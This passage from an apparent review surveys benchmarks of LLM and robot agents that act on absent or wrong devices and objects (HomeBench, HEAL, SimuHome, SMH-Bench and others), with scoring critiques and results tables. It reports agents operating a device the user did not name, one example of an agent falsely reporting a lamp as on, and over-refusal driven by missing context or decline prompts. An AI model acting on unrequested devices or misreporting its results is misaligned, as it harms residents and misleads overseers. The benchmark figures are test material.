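"In-context attention error" is a less useful label because it covers two different faults. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o sets a media player to the wrong volume. In another, the user asks for the air purifier in the storage room to be set to strong mode. The room has no air purifier, but GPT-4o still writes `store_room.airpurifiers.set_mode(high)`. Only the second error involves a fabricated device. For single-device requests, the two faults can be separated by the type of request. The 873 errors on impossible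 requests are commands that GPT-4o should not have issued, while the 120 on possible requests are wrong values or wrong devices. The 1,387 errors on mixed requests could be either.

Li and colleagues attribute 43.4 percent of GPT-4o's failures to in-context attention errors, but the counts don't show that hallucinated devices caused all of these. Of the 5,757 failed requests, at least 910 (the 873 and the 37) and at most 2,498 involved acting on something impossible, or between 16 and 43 percent.

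Even the 873 don't all involve missing devices. In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) adapted HomeBench to test small models that run inside the home. Their version of the test set has 4,063 single requests for an absent device and 2,523 for a function that the device lacks, a ratio of about 62 to 38. Li and colleagues did not count these separately. Nobody has published the same split for GPT-4o's errors, or reported how many of its commands went to a real device that the user had not mentioned.

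The 668 "key errors" are answers in the wrong format. If GPT-4o's wrongly formatted answers were otherwise right, counting them as correct would raise its success rate on possible single-device requests from 74.3 to 85.0 percent, close to its 87.1 percent on impossible ones. The misspelling of air conditioner in one of the worked examples may have caused some of these errors. Impossible requests have no key errors because any command is wrong there, whatever its format.

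### High scores from refusing

Even with the four examples, five of the 13 models had a lower overall success rate than the program that always answers `error_input`: Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and both Gemma models.

Averaging the success rates on valid and invalid single-device requests gives a fairer comparison, because a program that refuses every request then scores 50 percent no matter how many invalid requests the benchmark contains. By this measure, o3-mini with examples scores 86 percent, GPT-4o 81 percent and Qwen2.5-72B 59 percent. Gemma2-27B scores 45 percent, still below the program that always refuses, because it so rarely refuses.

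A retrieval experiment by Li and colleagues shows how a model can move towards blanket refusal without any change to the model. Because a request usually concerns only a few devices, they split the home's description by room and gave Qwen only the rooms that seemed relevant. They chose the rooms by converting each room's description and the user's request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then comparing them. They supplied every room above a similarity threshold, or the three most similar rooms if too few passed it.

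Qwen got worse at the kinds of request it had handled well and much better at those it had handled badly, because the retrieval step usually picked the wrong rooms. For single-device requests, retrieval supplied no useful information about device states in 74.5 percent of cases and none about functions in 76.0 percent. For multi-device requests, it found all the necessary states only about 7 percent of the time.

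If the prompt leaves out the bedroom, a request for the bedroom lamp looks just like a request for a missing device. In Li and colleagues' printed examples, Qwen answered `error_input` to every part of every request when it had no useful information. That answer was right for the impossible requests, wrong for the possible ones, and right for two of the five parts of a mixed request.

Qwen refused the lamp because the retrieval step had left it out of the prompt, and the instructions were to write `error_input` for anything not provided. Given that prompt, the refusal was not a hallucination. Qwen also had not become better at detecting missing devices. A rise in correct refusals may therefore mean only that the model is missing information about the home.

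### Fine-tuning and unseen devices

Training on HomeBench's own data works much better than adding examples to the prompt. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 138,917 training requests with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. After two passes through the data, the fine-tuned model outperformed GPT-4o with examples in its prompt on every type of request. Most of the improvement came in the first pass. The model's success rate on impossible single-device requests rose from zero to above 80 percent. Its success rate on multi-device requests with at least one possible part stayed below 70 percent, mostly because of false rejections and attention errors.

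To find out whether the model had merely memorised the devices, Li and colleagues tested it on two new ones, a smart bed and a pet feeder, and found that its performance held up. This is a modest test. The devices were new, but the rooms, the command format and the way of writing requests were not. (The published living-room code already includes a pet feeder, although the list of 15 device types used for the main dataset does not. The code may come from the version made for this test.)

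HomeBench's training and test sets also share homes and sentence templates, as Masood and colleagues point out, so the main test measures performance "on familiar homes and familiar phrasing". Their experiments suggest that this overlap raises scores. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and smaller model, on about 22,000 requests adapted from HomeBench. It got 89.7 percent right on the adapted test set, but only 67.0 percent in 20 new homes with new rooms and new types of device.

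The fine-tuned model did far worse when Masood and colleagues hid the function that a request needed, or left it unclear whether the device had it. It should have refused these requests, but did so only 24.5 percent of the time, even though it had seen thousands of refusals in training. There were 200 requests in this group, so the margin of error is about 6 points either way, too small to explain the poor result. Masood and colleagues suspect that a model fine-tuned in this way relies on patterns that link requests to commands, and makes less use of the description it is given. If so, a high score on HomeBench after fine-tuning is poor evidence that a model checks whether a device exists.

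### Models from 2026

Su and colleagues give the most recent HomeBench scores for multi-device requests that are either wholly possible or wholly impossible. The scores don't include any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. CoEvo-RSI, in the last row, is Qwen3.5-9B after further training, together with software that evolved alongside it.

| System | Success on 245 valid multi-device requests | Success on 97 invalid multi-device requests |
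|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.0% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.1% | 83.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 54.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 53.9% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 63.9% |
| CoEvo-RSI | 75.5% | 84.5% |

The best of these systems are clearly ahead of o3-mini on the possible requests, where it led in 2025 with 57.5 percent. CoEvo-RSI leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro on these by one request, 185 to 184. The improvement on impossible requests is uncertain, because the top score of 84.5 percent (82 out of 97) has an interval from about 76 to 90 percent, which includes the 79.2 percent that o1-mini had already reached with examples.

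Three different systems each scored exactly 82 out of 97. This may be a coincidence, or some of the 15 requests each one failed could have faulty stored answers. Masood and colleagues removed requests whose stored answer used an undefined action or an out-of-range value, and later dropped another 1,310 of their 15,476 test requests (8.5 percent) because the stored answers were inconsistent. If the original test set has a similar share of errors, a perfect model could not score much above 90 percent, and small differences between high scores would mean little. Comparing which requests the three systems failed would help show whether faulty answers explain the identical scores.

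For mixed requests, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* reports an F1 of 86.2 percent for GPT-5-mini and 86.3 percent for Grok 4.1 on a random sample of 250, with a margin of error of up to 6.2 points. These scores are close to the 85.6 percent that o3-mini reached in 2025 when given examples. The comparison is rough because the newer study averages the F1 scores of individual requests, whereas HomeBench calculates a single F1 from all the operations pooled together.

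Even small models now do well on HomeBench's original requests once the faulty answers are removed. Masood and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-4B scores 78.8 percent with HomeBench's prompt and 99.8 percent after fine-tuning. When they had GPT-5 reword the requests, the model without fine-tuning fell to 42.4 percent on colloquial but still explicit requests, and to 19.6 percent on requests that stated only a goal, such as making the bedroom cooler. Part of the drop on goals may be due to the scoring, since a request to cool a bedroom can have several good answers and the test accepts only one. This doesn't explain the drop on colloquial requests, which specify the same device and setting as the originals.

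## Experiments that alter the scene to provoke hallucination

Some experiments start with a task that makes sense, alter the instruction or the scene, and compare the results. HomeBench's impossible requests aren't altered versions of its possible ones, so its scores can't show whether a model would have got an impossible request right if the device had been there. In HEAL, Chakraborty and colleagues compared original and altered tasks using 12 language models as robot planners. On the original tasks, 11 of the 12 rarely mentioned an object that wasn't in the scene, but most of them did so often when the scene contradicted the task.

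### Four alterations

The planner receives the instruction and a list of each object's current and possible states. Each goal it writes specifies either an object's state (the light is on) or a relation between two objects (the book is on the shelf).

The original tasks come from the benchmark in *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They consist of 338 instructions for 26 activities in VirtualHome and 100 tasks in BEHAVIOR, both household simulators. BEHAVIOR instructions closely match the required goals, while VirtualHome tasks leave more to the planner, which has to work out, for example, that writing an email involves a computer and a keyboard. Chakraborty and colleagues made 2,574 altered prompts from these tasks.

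| Alteration | Example | Hallucinated goal | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a distractor to the instruction | The robot must shelve books without bumping into the printer, but there is no printer | Do not touch the printer | 438 |
| Remove a needed object from the scene | The robot must put books in a carton, but the list has no books | Two books are in the carton | 1,260 |
| Rename objects in the scene | The instruction mentions a bucket, which the list calls a pail | The bucket is next to the basin | 438 |
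| Replace the scene with an unrelated one | The robot must put a book on a shelf, but the list has only a scanner, a table and a floor | The book is on the shelf | 438 |

GPT-4o wrote the synonyms and up to three distractors per instruction. Neither should change the plan, so the original goals remain the right answer. For removed objects and contradictory scenes, Chakraborty and colleagues expect no plan, which is debatable when only one object is missing. If the soap is gone, a robot could still load the washing machine and report the problem, and HomeBench's scoring would require it to do the possible part.

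### CHAIR and POPE

Chakraborty and colleagues define hallucination with a yes-or-no indicator, H, and measure it with two metrics that researchers first used for image captions.

- H = 1 if the output mentions an object that is not in the scene or a state that is not allowed, and 0 otherwise
- CHAIR = hallucinated items mentioned ÷ all items mentioned
- POPE = absent objects that the output mentions ÷ absent objects checked

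They calculate CHAIR separately for objects and states. For POPE, they list absent objects and ask questions about each output, such as "Is a washing machine mentioned?"

Suppose the instruction is to do the laundry, but the scene has only a table, a cupboard and a plate. POPE checks the plan for a prepared list of missing objects, here the soap, the clothes and the washing machine. If the plan mentions the washing machine and all three real objects, CHAIR is 25 percent (one of four) and POPE is 33 percent (one of three). If the plan leaves out the table and the plate, CHAIR rises to 50 percent while POPE stays the same. CHAIR therefore penalises short plans, which is why Chakraborty and colleagues also report POPE. But POPE misses any invented object that isn't on the list.

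The rule for states is less clear. As written, the formula checks a state against the states of all objects, so a goal to have the lamp "folded" would pass because clothes can be folded. The paper's discussion of examples describes a stricter rule, under which the state must be on that object's own list.

### How much the alterations matter

The table shows object hallucination in VirtualHome for some of the models, in percent. Each pair gives CHAIR first and POPE second. The original tasks have only a CHAIR score because there was no list of absent objects to check.

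| Model | Original | Distractor | Removed object | Synonym | Contradictory scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 / 60.5 | 20.4 / 36.6 | 17.0 / 27.4 | 38.5 / 66.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 / 21.0 | 22.8 / 46.7 | 8.0 / 21.8 | 37.6 / 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 / 3.5 | 7.6 / 31.1 | 22.6 / 27.0 | 36.8 / 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 / 0.2 | 16.6 / 45.5 | 31.0 / 36.6 | 14.4 / 40.1 |
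| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.2 / 8.3 | 3.0 / 7.2 | 6.0 / 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 22.4 / 50.9 | 5.7 / 7.8 | 36.0 / 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 1.3 | 2.1 / 5.2 | 14.4 / 39.0 | 12.7 / 20.0 | 18.4 / 47.1 |

In contradictory scenes, GPT-4o mentioned 60.9 percent of the absent objects checked (the POPE score), but these made up only about 37 percent of the objects in its plans (the CHAIR score) because it also mentioned many real ones. In BEHAVIOR, the CHAIR scores were higher than the POPE scores. GPT-4o scored 31.9 percent by CHAIR and 9.9 percent by POPE, and Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, scored 73.1 and 19.7 percent. Gemma mentioned few of the absent objects but even fewer real ones. Compared with its VirtualHome scores of 52.6 percent by CHAIR and 66.8 percent by POPE, Gemma did worse in BEHAVIOR by CHAIR but better by POPE.

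The abstract describes rates up to 40 times higher than with the original prompts, but in the table Gemini 2.5 Flash goes from 0.5 to 36.0 percent, a factor of 72. The difference in percentage points is more useful, because ratios mean little when the starting rate is close to zero, and no ratio can be calculated for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which started at zero.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, it hallucinated about twice as much in contradictory scenes, as measured by CHAIR, but made fewer errors with distractors and synonyms. Chakraborty and colleagues don't explain the difference, though the written reasoning of two smaller models may help explain it. One model correctly wrote that the washing machine "isn't listed, which is a problem", but then concluded that it was perhaps part of the scene anyway.

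### Right meaning, wrong name

Whether a synonym counts as a hallucination is partly a matter of definition, but the choice affects how models compare in HEAL. Averaged over the four alterations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a CHAIR score of 16.1 percent, worse than the 11.9 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning. Leaving out the synonym prompts puts Claude slightly ahead, at 11.1 percent against 11.6. Much of Claude's apparent hallucination came from using the instruction's word for an object that was in the scene.

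Some of the new names may also be poor synonyms. Chakraborty and colleagues told GPT-4o not to reuse any part of the original name and gave it examples such as "mess hall" for a dining room. A planner that kept calling it a dining room would count as hallucinating under this rule. A lookup table of synonyms could fix such mismatches, but it would not help when an object, such as a washing machine, is missing from the scene.

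The printer example has a similar weakness. A goal of not touching a printer is already met in a room without one. The planner shouldn't have mentioned the printer, but this goal is less harmful than one that sends a robot to look for it. Both metrics treat the two goals alike.

### Right names, wrong plan

The opposite problem, where the metrics miss an error, is more serious. When a model turns on the shower in place of a missing washing machine, H, CHAIR and POPE are all zero, because the shower is in the scene. In another case, the task was to wax the dust off a vehicle that wasn't there, and the model planned to dust the bed and the door.

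Chakraborty and colleagues therefore took the VirtualHome outputs without hallucinations and counted how many refused the task or gave an empty plan.

| Model | Refused or empty, removed object | Refused or empty, contradictory scene |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.1% | 19.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 2.7% | 17.3% |

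Among Claude's outputs without hallucinations, about a third still planned something in contradictory scenes, compared with 94 percent when one object was removed. Some of the plans made with an object missing may have been sensible attempts at the part of the task that was still possible, but in a contradictory scene no part is possible. These percentages exclude outputs with hallucinations (H = 1), and the published tables don't give the share of such outputs, so we can't tell from them how often each model refused overall.

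Even on feasible tasks, avoiding hallucination is a poor indicator of plan quality. Claude's outputs without hallucinations had an F1 score against the reference goals of 39.6 percent on original tasks and 39.1 percent on tasks with distractors.

### Adding a picture or a correction

The planners in the main experiment receive no images of the room. In a smaller test, Chakraborty and colleagues took three models that accept images and gave them the scene as a picture, a list, or both. They used only distractors, because the other alterations would have required new pictures.

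| Model | Picture | List | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 31.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| LLaMA-11B-Vision | 46.9% | 41.5% | 36.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% | 33.0% | 24.1% |

These are POPE scores, so lower is better. Each model did better with both sources, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to checking one against the other. All three still mentioned about a quarter or more of the absent objects.

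They also tried to get models to correct themselves, using either a general message that the answer was inconsistent with the scene or a message naming the objects that were not there. With distractors, naming the objects nearly solved the problem, reducing Llama-3-8B's POPE score from 60.5 percent to zero. In contradictory scenes, the general message reduced the score from 66.5 to 59.1 percent, and naming the objects reduced it to 25.4 percent, meaning the model still put about a quarter of the missing objects in its plan.

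For Gemma-2-9B in contradictory scenes, naming the objects scored much better than the general message on POPE (34.7 percent against 60.6) but about the same on CHAIR (38.2 against 38.8). The model may have mentioned fewer objects of every kind, or replaced the named objects with other absent ones.

Only a program that already knows what is in the scene can name the missing objects. A smart home's device registry has that information, but a verifier with access to the registry could block the command instead.

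### Robot arms that reach for absent objects

Vision-language-action models produce movements rather than object names that CHAIR or POPE could count, so researchers have to watch where the arm goes. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) alters a set of simulated robot-arm tasks called LIBERO. In one task, a model was told to put salad dressing in a basket. When the salad dressing was removed, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When the bottle was put back and the instruction was replaced with nonsense such as "xxx", the arm still picked up the salad dressing.

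This suggests that the model had memorised a movement, but doesn't show what triggers it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tests whether the trigger is the scene or the instruction by keeping a familiar scene and requesting a different object in it. Three models went to the location from the scene's original task, regardless of the new request. For others, the instruction affected where they reached, but the camera image did not. They went to the place where the requested object had stood in training, even when a different object was there.

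*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports rates for eight models. It leaves the LIBERO scene unchanged and alters the instruction so that the task no longer makes sense, for example by naming an absent object or destination. It then compares each run with one in which the same model starts from the same position but receives the valid instruction. The table shows results for instructions that mention something absent.

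| Model | Completes the task with a valid instruction | Completes the original task anyway | Approach to the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.8% | 32.0% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 79.0% | 94.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 66.0% | 93.9% |
| π0-FAST | 77.3% | 45.2% | 90.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 76.8% | 91.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 93.8% | 78.5% | 94.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.2% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| UniVLA | 79.8% | 60.2% | 91.9% |

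On average, the models completed the original task 64 percent of the time, even though the instruction no longer described it. When the changed word named the object to pick up, completing the original task was a wrong-entity error, like the one with the study dehumidifier.

"Approach" measures how far the gripper closed in on the original object, relative to the valid run. OpenVLA completed only 32 percent of these tasks, but its approach was 88 percent of that in the valid run. Hou and colleagues call this pattern, in which the robot tries to do the task and fails, "Failed Persistence". Counting such failures as refusals would make the robot look more cautious than it is. The measure is imperfect because, on a small table, an arm heading for something else may also get closer to the original object.

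Telling the models to check whether the task made sense didn't reliably help. Across all types of faulty instruction, this added text reduced π0-FAST's completions by 20.8 percentage points, but it also reduced the model's success with valid instructions by 38.8 points. The text seems to have disrupted the model more than it made the model careful.

Training works better, at least on material like the training data. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) taught a model to answer in words when an instruction mentions an absent object. In a scene with a jar, the model should respond to "close the blue safe" by asking whether the user means the jar, and it should decline "open the top elephant." On nine simulated tasks, the trained model detected all of the plausible mistakes. The paper reports that it also detected 97.78 percent of the absurd requests, although the rates in its table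 average 95.6 percent. The original model, which had not been trained to object, detected none of either kind. Success on valid instructions was 42.7 percent after training and 38.7 percent for the baseline, a difference within the margin of error.

The preprint's abstract gives a 97.56 percent improvement in detection, while the abstract of Hsieh and colleagues' conference version gives 58.89 percent.

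In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a larger set of more than 14,000 faulty instructions, many made by changing a word in a real one, so that "push the blue block" becomes "push the orange block". Their test starts with a faulty instruction and continues with valid tasks, but the success rate counts only the valid tasks. Their model's 14.5-point lead on the last task therefore measures how well it carried out later instructions, not how often it refused the faulty one.

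### Planners that should decline

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on photographs from robot datasets, paired with 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or ask about. The models had to say what they would do as a robot. Of the instructions, 1,250 mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph.

| Model | Declined or asked when the object was absent |
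|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% |

GPT-5.4 is much newer than anything in HEAL, so the problem hasn't disappeared with better models. The absent objects, such as a rubber duck, would also have been surprising in the scene, so their absence should be easier to notice than a missing oven in a kitchen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have had a small advantage because it also listed what each photograph lacked. If it overlooked an object while making a list, it might overlook the same object in the test and get credit for declining.

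The remaining percentages are not hallucination rates. GPT-5.4 went ahead with 1,120 of the 1,250 requests for absent objects, but Yeke and colleagues classified only 430 of its failures, across all types of instruction, as "Invented Target". In another 287 failures, it planned to search for the object and assumed it would find it.

More reasoning made the results slightly worse here too. GPT-5.4 Mini declined 12.7 percent of requests for absent objects without reasoning and 7.0 percent with a medium amount. A prompt that explicitly allowed the model to decline had a far larger effect. In a sample of 1,000 instructions of all types, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined 18.2 percent without that prompt and 90.8 percent with it. But the benchmark has no valid instructions, so it can't measure how many useful requests the new prompt would make the robot refuse.

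A robot that can move also has to decide when to stop looking. In *VLN-NF* (2026), an agent has to explore before it can conclude that an object is absent. Giving the agent a "not found" action can make it give up too early, which is a false rejection.

### From provoked rates to ordinary use

The original tasks give a better idea of how often planners invent things without being provoked. Li, Zhao and colleagues had 18 models write action sequences for them and sorted the failures. They count non-existent objects or actions as "grammar errors", along with malformed output. Missing steps and actions that the object doesn't allow are "runtime errors", which would probably include a command to set the speed of an on/off fan. In VirtualHome, 2.0 percent of GPT-4o's plans failed because of hallucination and 15.1 percent because of a missing step. In BEHAVIOR, the figures were 1 and 36 percent.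 Some models hallucinated more often, including Claude 3 Opus, which did so in 17 percent of its VirtualHome plans.

Hallucination rates measured by provoking the agent apply only when the provoking situation occurs, so estimating the rate in ordinary use also requires knowing how often it occurs. Hsieh and colleagues caution that their mix of faulty instructions may not match the mix in real use. Suppose, for example, that GPT-4o's CHAIR score is 1.0 percent for ordinary tasks and 36.8 percent for contradictory scenes, and that its plans mention about the same number of objects in both. Its overall score would be about 1.4 percent if one task in 100 involved a contradictory scene, and about 4.6 percent if one in ten did.

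A task may still be possible for a robot even when the scene contradicts it. A robot asked to do the laundry while in the kitchen might list only a table, a cupboard and a plate, but the washing machine may well be in another room, and the robot should go and look. HEAL treats the object list as complete, which is reasonable for a smart home with a full device registry but not for a robot that can see only one room.

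## Scoring by what happens in a simulated home

A smart-home agent doesn't always receive the full device registry in its prompt, so it may have to find out which devices exist. Some benchmarks test this in a simulated home, where the agent can query devices, send commands and read error messages. They score the home's final state rather than the text of a single reply. This is closer to real use, but an agent can call a device that doesn't exist, read the error, correct itself and still pass.

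### Attempted and executed hallucinations

Suppose a resident asks the agent to turn on the bedroom lamp, and the agent calls `bedroom.light.turn_on()`. The bedroom has no device with that name, so the simulator returns an error and nothing changes. This is an attempted hallucination, but the agent can still fulfill the request if it then looks up the bedroom's devices and turns on the lamp. HomeBench would mark the first command wrong and would not score the recovery.

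Hallucinated commands that execute and change the home are usually wrong-entity errors, because commands to fabricated devices and functions normally fail. Scoring the home's final state therefore detects wrong-entity errors better than it detects fabricated devices.

The number of wrong-entity errors a benchmark finds depends on which devices it checks. The table shows five ways the agent could respond to the request for the lamp when the lamp and the kitchen light are both off at the start.

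| What the agent does | Check of the lamp only | Check of every device |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on the lamp | Pass | Pass |
| Calls the non-existent bedroom light, reads the error, turns on the lamp | Pass | Pass |
| Turns on the kitchen light, then the lamp | Pass | Fail |
| Turns on the kitchen light, turns it off again, then turns on the lamp | Pass | Pass |
| Calls the non-existent bedroom light, then reports that the lamp is on | Fail | Fail |

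An agent that recovers from a fabricated device, or undoes a wrong-entity error, gets the same score as one that made no mistake.

### SimuHome

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) describes a simulator built on Matter, an industry standard for how smart-home devices communicate. Matter groups a device's functions into "clusters", such as On/Off, Fan Control and Level Control, which sets brightness. In SimuHome, a plain light has the On/Off cluster but not Level Control, so a command to dim it would use a fabricated function.

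The agent starts without a full description of the home. It works in a loop called ReAct, in which it writes a thought, calls one tool and reads the result. It has tools for listing rooms, listing the devices in a room, reading a device's functions, sending commands and scheduling them. The prompt includes a warning that users may ask for devices that don't exist and an instruction to check, so the results are for agents that had been warned about such requests.

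Devices in SimuHome also affect their surroundings. Every tenth of a second of simulated time, the program updates each room's temperature, humidity, light and air quality. For all of these except light, it adds up the effects of the running devices and then moves the value slightly towards the room's normal level:

new value = v + α × Δt × (b − v)

Here v is the value after the devices' effects, b is the normal level, Δt is 0.1 seconds, and α sets how quickly the room recovers. With the default settings, a change in humidity halves about 70 seconds after the device stops, while a change in temperature takes about an hour to halve. If an agent ran a humidifier by mistake and turned it off, the room's humidity would show little sign of the mistake a few minutes later.

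The benchmark has six types of request: questions about the home, vague complaints such as "It feels too sticky here", commands to a named device, and three kinds of scheduling. Each type has 50 feasible and 50 infeasible episodes, for a total of 600. In the infeasible episodes, a device is missing, the relevant devices are already running at full power, or the times in the request contradict each other. For example, one user wrongly believes it is 6 p.m. and wants a light to come on "five minutes later at 6:05".

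For feasible requests that change something, the simulator compares the final state with a stored goal. If the request names a device, that device must have exactly the right settings. After a vague complaint, the room's temperature, humidity, light or air quality must have moved in the right direction. For scheduled commands, the simulator jumps ahead to the chosen time and checks the devices then.

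The final state can't show whether an agent handled an infeasible request well, because an agent that explains the problem and one that does nothing leave the home in the same condition. Seo and colleagues therefore use a language model to judge the agent's steps and final answer, which introduces its own reliability problems. In the missing-device episodes, they also require the agent to have looked up the relevant room. The program that always answers `error_input`, which outscored most models on HomeBench, would fail these episodes because it never looks up the room.

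The table shows success rates, in percent, for eight of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Named device, feasible | Named device, missing | Vague complaint, feasible | Vague complaint, infeasible | Set time, feasible | Set time, contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86 | 92 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 | 72 | 60 | 56 | 44 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 88 | 44 | 44 | 50 | 12 |
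| GPT-4.1-mini | 64 | 76 | 62 | 28 | 26 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 74 | 66 | 54 | 22 | 44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88 | 74 | 52 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 68 | 62 | 30 | 18 | 14 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 | 24 | 14 | 32 | 2 | 0 |

The better models usually reject a command to a missing device. With only 50 episodes per column, GPT-4.1's score of 88 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 76 to 95 percent, which is too wide to distinguish it from GPT-5.1's. But GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before acting, took an average of 54 seconds to handle these commands, compared with nine seconds for GPT-4.1.

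### Blindness and mishandling

Seo and colleagues sorted GPT-4.1's failures on infeasible requests into two main types. In *contradiction blindness*, the agent doesn't notice the problem and treats the request as valid. One of their examples is dimming a light that can only be on or off. In *contradiction mishandling*, the agent notices the problem but responds wrongly, for example by operating another device instead of telling the user.

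| Infeasible request | Mishandling | Blindness | Judge's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a missing device | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Vague complaint | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| Command to a missing device | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Schedule for a set time | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Schedule linked to another device finishing | 7 | 25 | 1 |
| Schedule for devices to finish together | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| All | 50 | 100 | 4 |

Blindness accounts for 65 percent of the 154 failures and mishandling for 32 percent. These shares are misleading about non-existent devices, because 95 of the 100 cases of blindness involved scheduling. Overlooking a conflict between two times is a different fault from inventing a device. When the user asked about a missing device or tried to control one, GPT-4.1 noticed every time, and its 14 errors were all mishandling.

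This is partly because the agent retrieves a short list of the devices in one room, whereas a model taking HomeBench has to identify what is missing from a prompt of more than 3,000 tokens.

An agent can detect that a device is missing and still act on the wrong one. In one case, the user wanted a warmer kitchen, but the kitchen had no heat pump, and GPT-4.1 turned on the one in the living room. This is the same wrong-entity error as with the study dehumidifier, except that here the record of the agent's steps shows it had detected that the right device was missing.

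The 50 cases of mishandling include both wrong-entity errors and cases where the agent ignored the instruction to explain the problem, and Seo and colleagues don't give separate counts. They analysed only GPT-4.1 this way, and weaker models may well overlook missing devices more often.

### Learning from errors

Seo and colleagues examined four models more closely and found that in over 40 percent of successful episodes with a named device, the agent made an invalid call and then recovered. A benchmark that scored only the first command would have counted all of these episodes as failures.

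The share of successes that began with a fabricated device could be much smaller than this figure of over 40 percent, because the published results don't separate the kinds of invalid call. An invalid call may name a device that isn't there, but it may also set a purifier's fan speed before turning the purifier on, or use the wrong Matter identifier for a real function.

When an agent schedules a command, SimuHome confirms that it has stored the schedule but doesn't check whether the command will work. If the command later fails, the agent receives no error. An agent could therefore schedule a 7 p.m. command for a fan that doesn't exist and have no reason to doubt that it had completed the task.

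Seo and colleagues tried two remedies on the 85 feasible scheduling tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed. First, they prompted it every five minutes to review its schedule and the state of the home, including just after the command was due to run, and it fixed seven. Then they had a simulated user tell it that the device was not in the expected state, and it fixed 52 of the 85. GPT-4.1 could often repair a mistake it was told about but rarely found one by checking. High scores on SimuHome's immediate commands may therefore depend on the simulator's clear error messages, which some real devices don't provide.

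### Devices that should stay as they were

SimuHome's check for a named device, as Seo and colleagues describe it, covers only the settings in the goal, so an agent that turned on both the right lamp and a wrong one could pass. *SMH-Bench*, which researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities released in June 2026, avoids this problem by also checking the rest of the home.

SMH-Bench has 1,100 tasks in seven categories, ranging from simple commands to automations and requests that rely on a user's known preferences. Its simulator checks that each operation exists on the device and that every parameter has the right type and an allowed value. This is stricter than Jin and colleagues' verifier, which ignores the parameter. If a check fails, the simulator rejects the operation and leaves the home unchanged.

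When a task that changes the home ends, a program compares the devices' states with their states before the run. The devices the user meant must have the right settings, and all others must be unchanged, so the comparison can catch wrong-entity errors. If the user wanted the bedroom fan on and the agent turned on the study fan instead, the command is valid and the simulator runs it, but the run fails the check because the study fan should not have changed.

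The comparison misses a mistake if the agent set the wrong device to a state it was already in, or if the agent undid the mistake before the end.

SMH-Bench also has no requests like those for the oven or the store-room dehumidifier. GPT-5 wrote the tasks from a description of each home, under rules meant to prevent it from mentioning rooms that don't exist or functions that a device lacks. The benchmark can test whether an agent picks the wrong device when the right one is available, but not what the agent does when there is no right device.

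### Counting rejected calls

The researchers classified errors from failed tasks for four models. The table shows the counts for agents that looked up devices with tools.

| Error | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required change to a device missing | 44 | 53 | 116 | 113 |
| Automation condition missing or wrong | 31 | 21 | 62 | 31 |
| Call without a required argument | 33 | 56 | 9 | 16 |
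| Call with an empty value | 32 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Other invalid call | 3 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Too many calls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

In one failed task, the user wanted to start a water heater. The agent found the right heater and function. The function needs a mode, a quantity of water and a temperature, but the agent supplied only the mode. The simulator rejected the call, so it had no effect on the home. Healy and colleagues' definition would make this a hallucinated call because required arguments are missing, though most people would probably call it carelessness.

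SMH-Bench lists "wrong names" under invalid calls, but in the published counts the term refers to argument names, not device names. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 73 such errors, 18.2 percent of its total, when it answered directly from a full description of the home instead of using tools. The other three models made none. Lin and colleagues' definition of hallucination includes invented arguments, so these 73 errors are SMH-Bench's closest equivalent to a count of fabrications.

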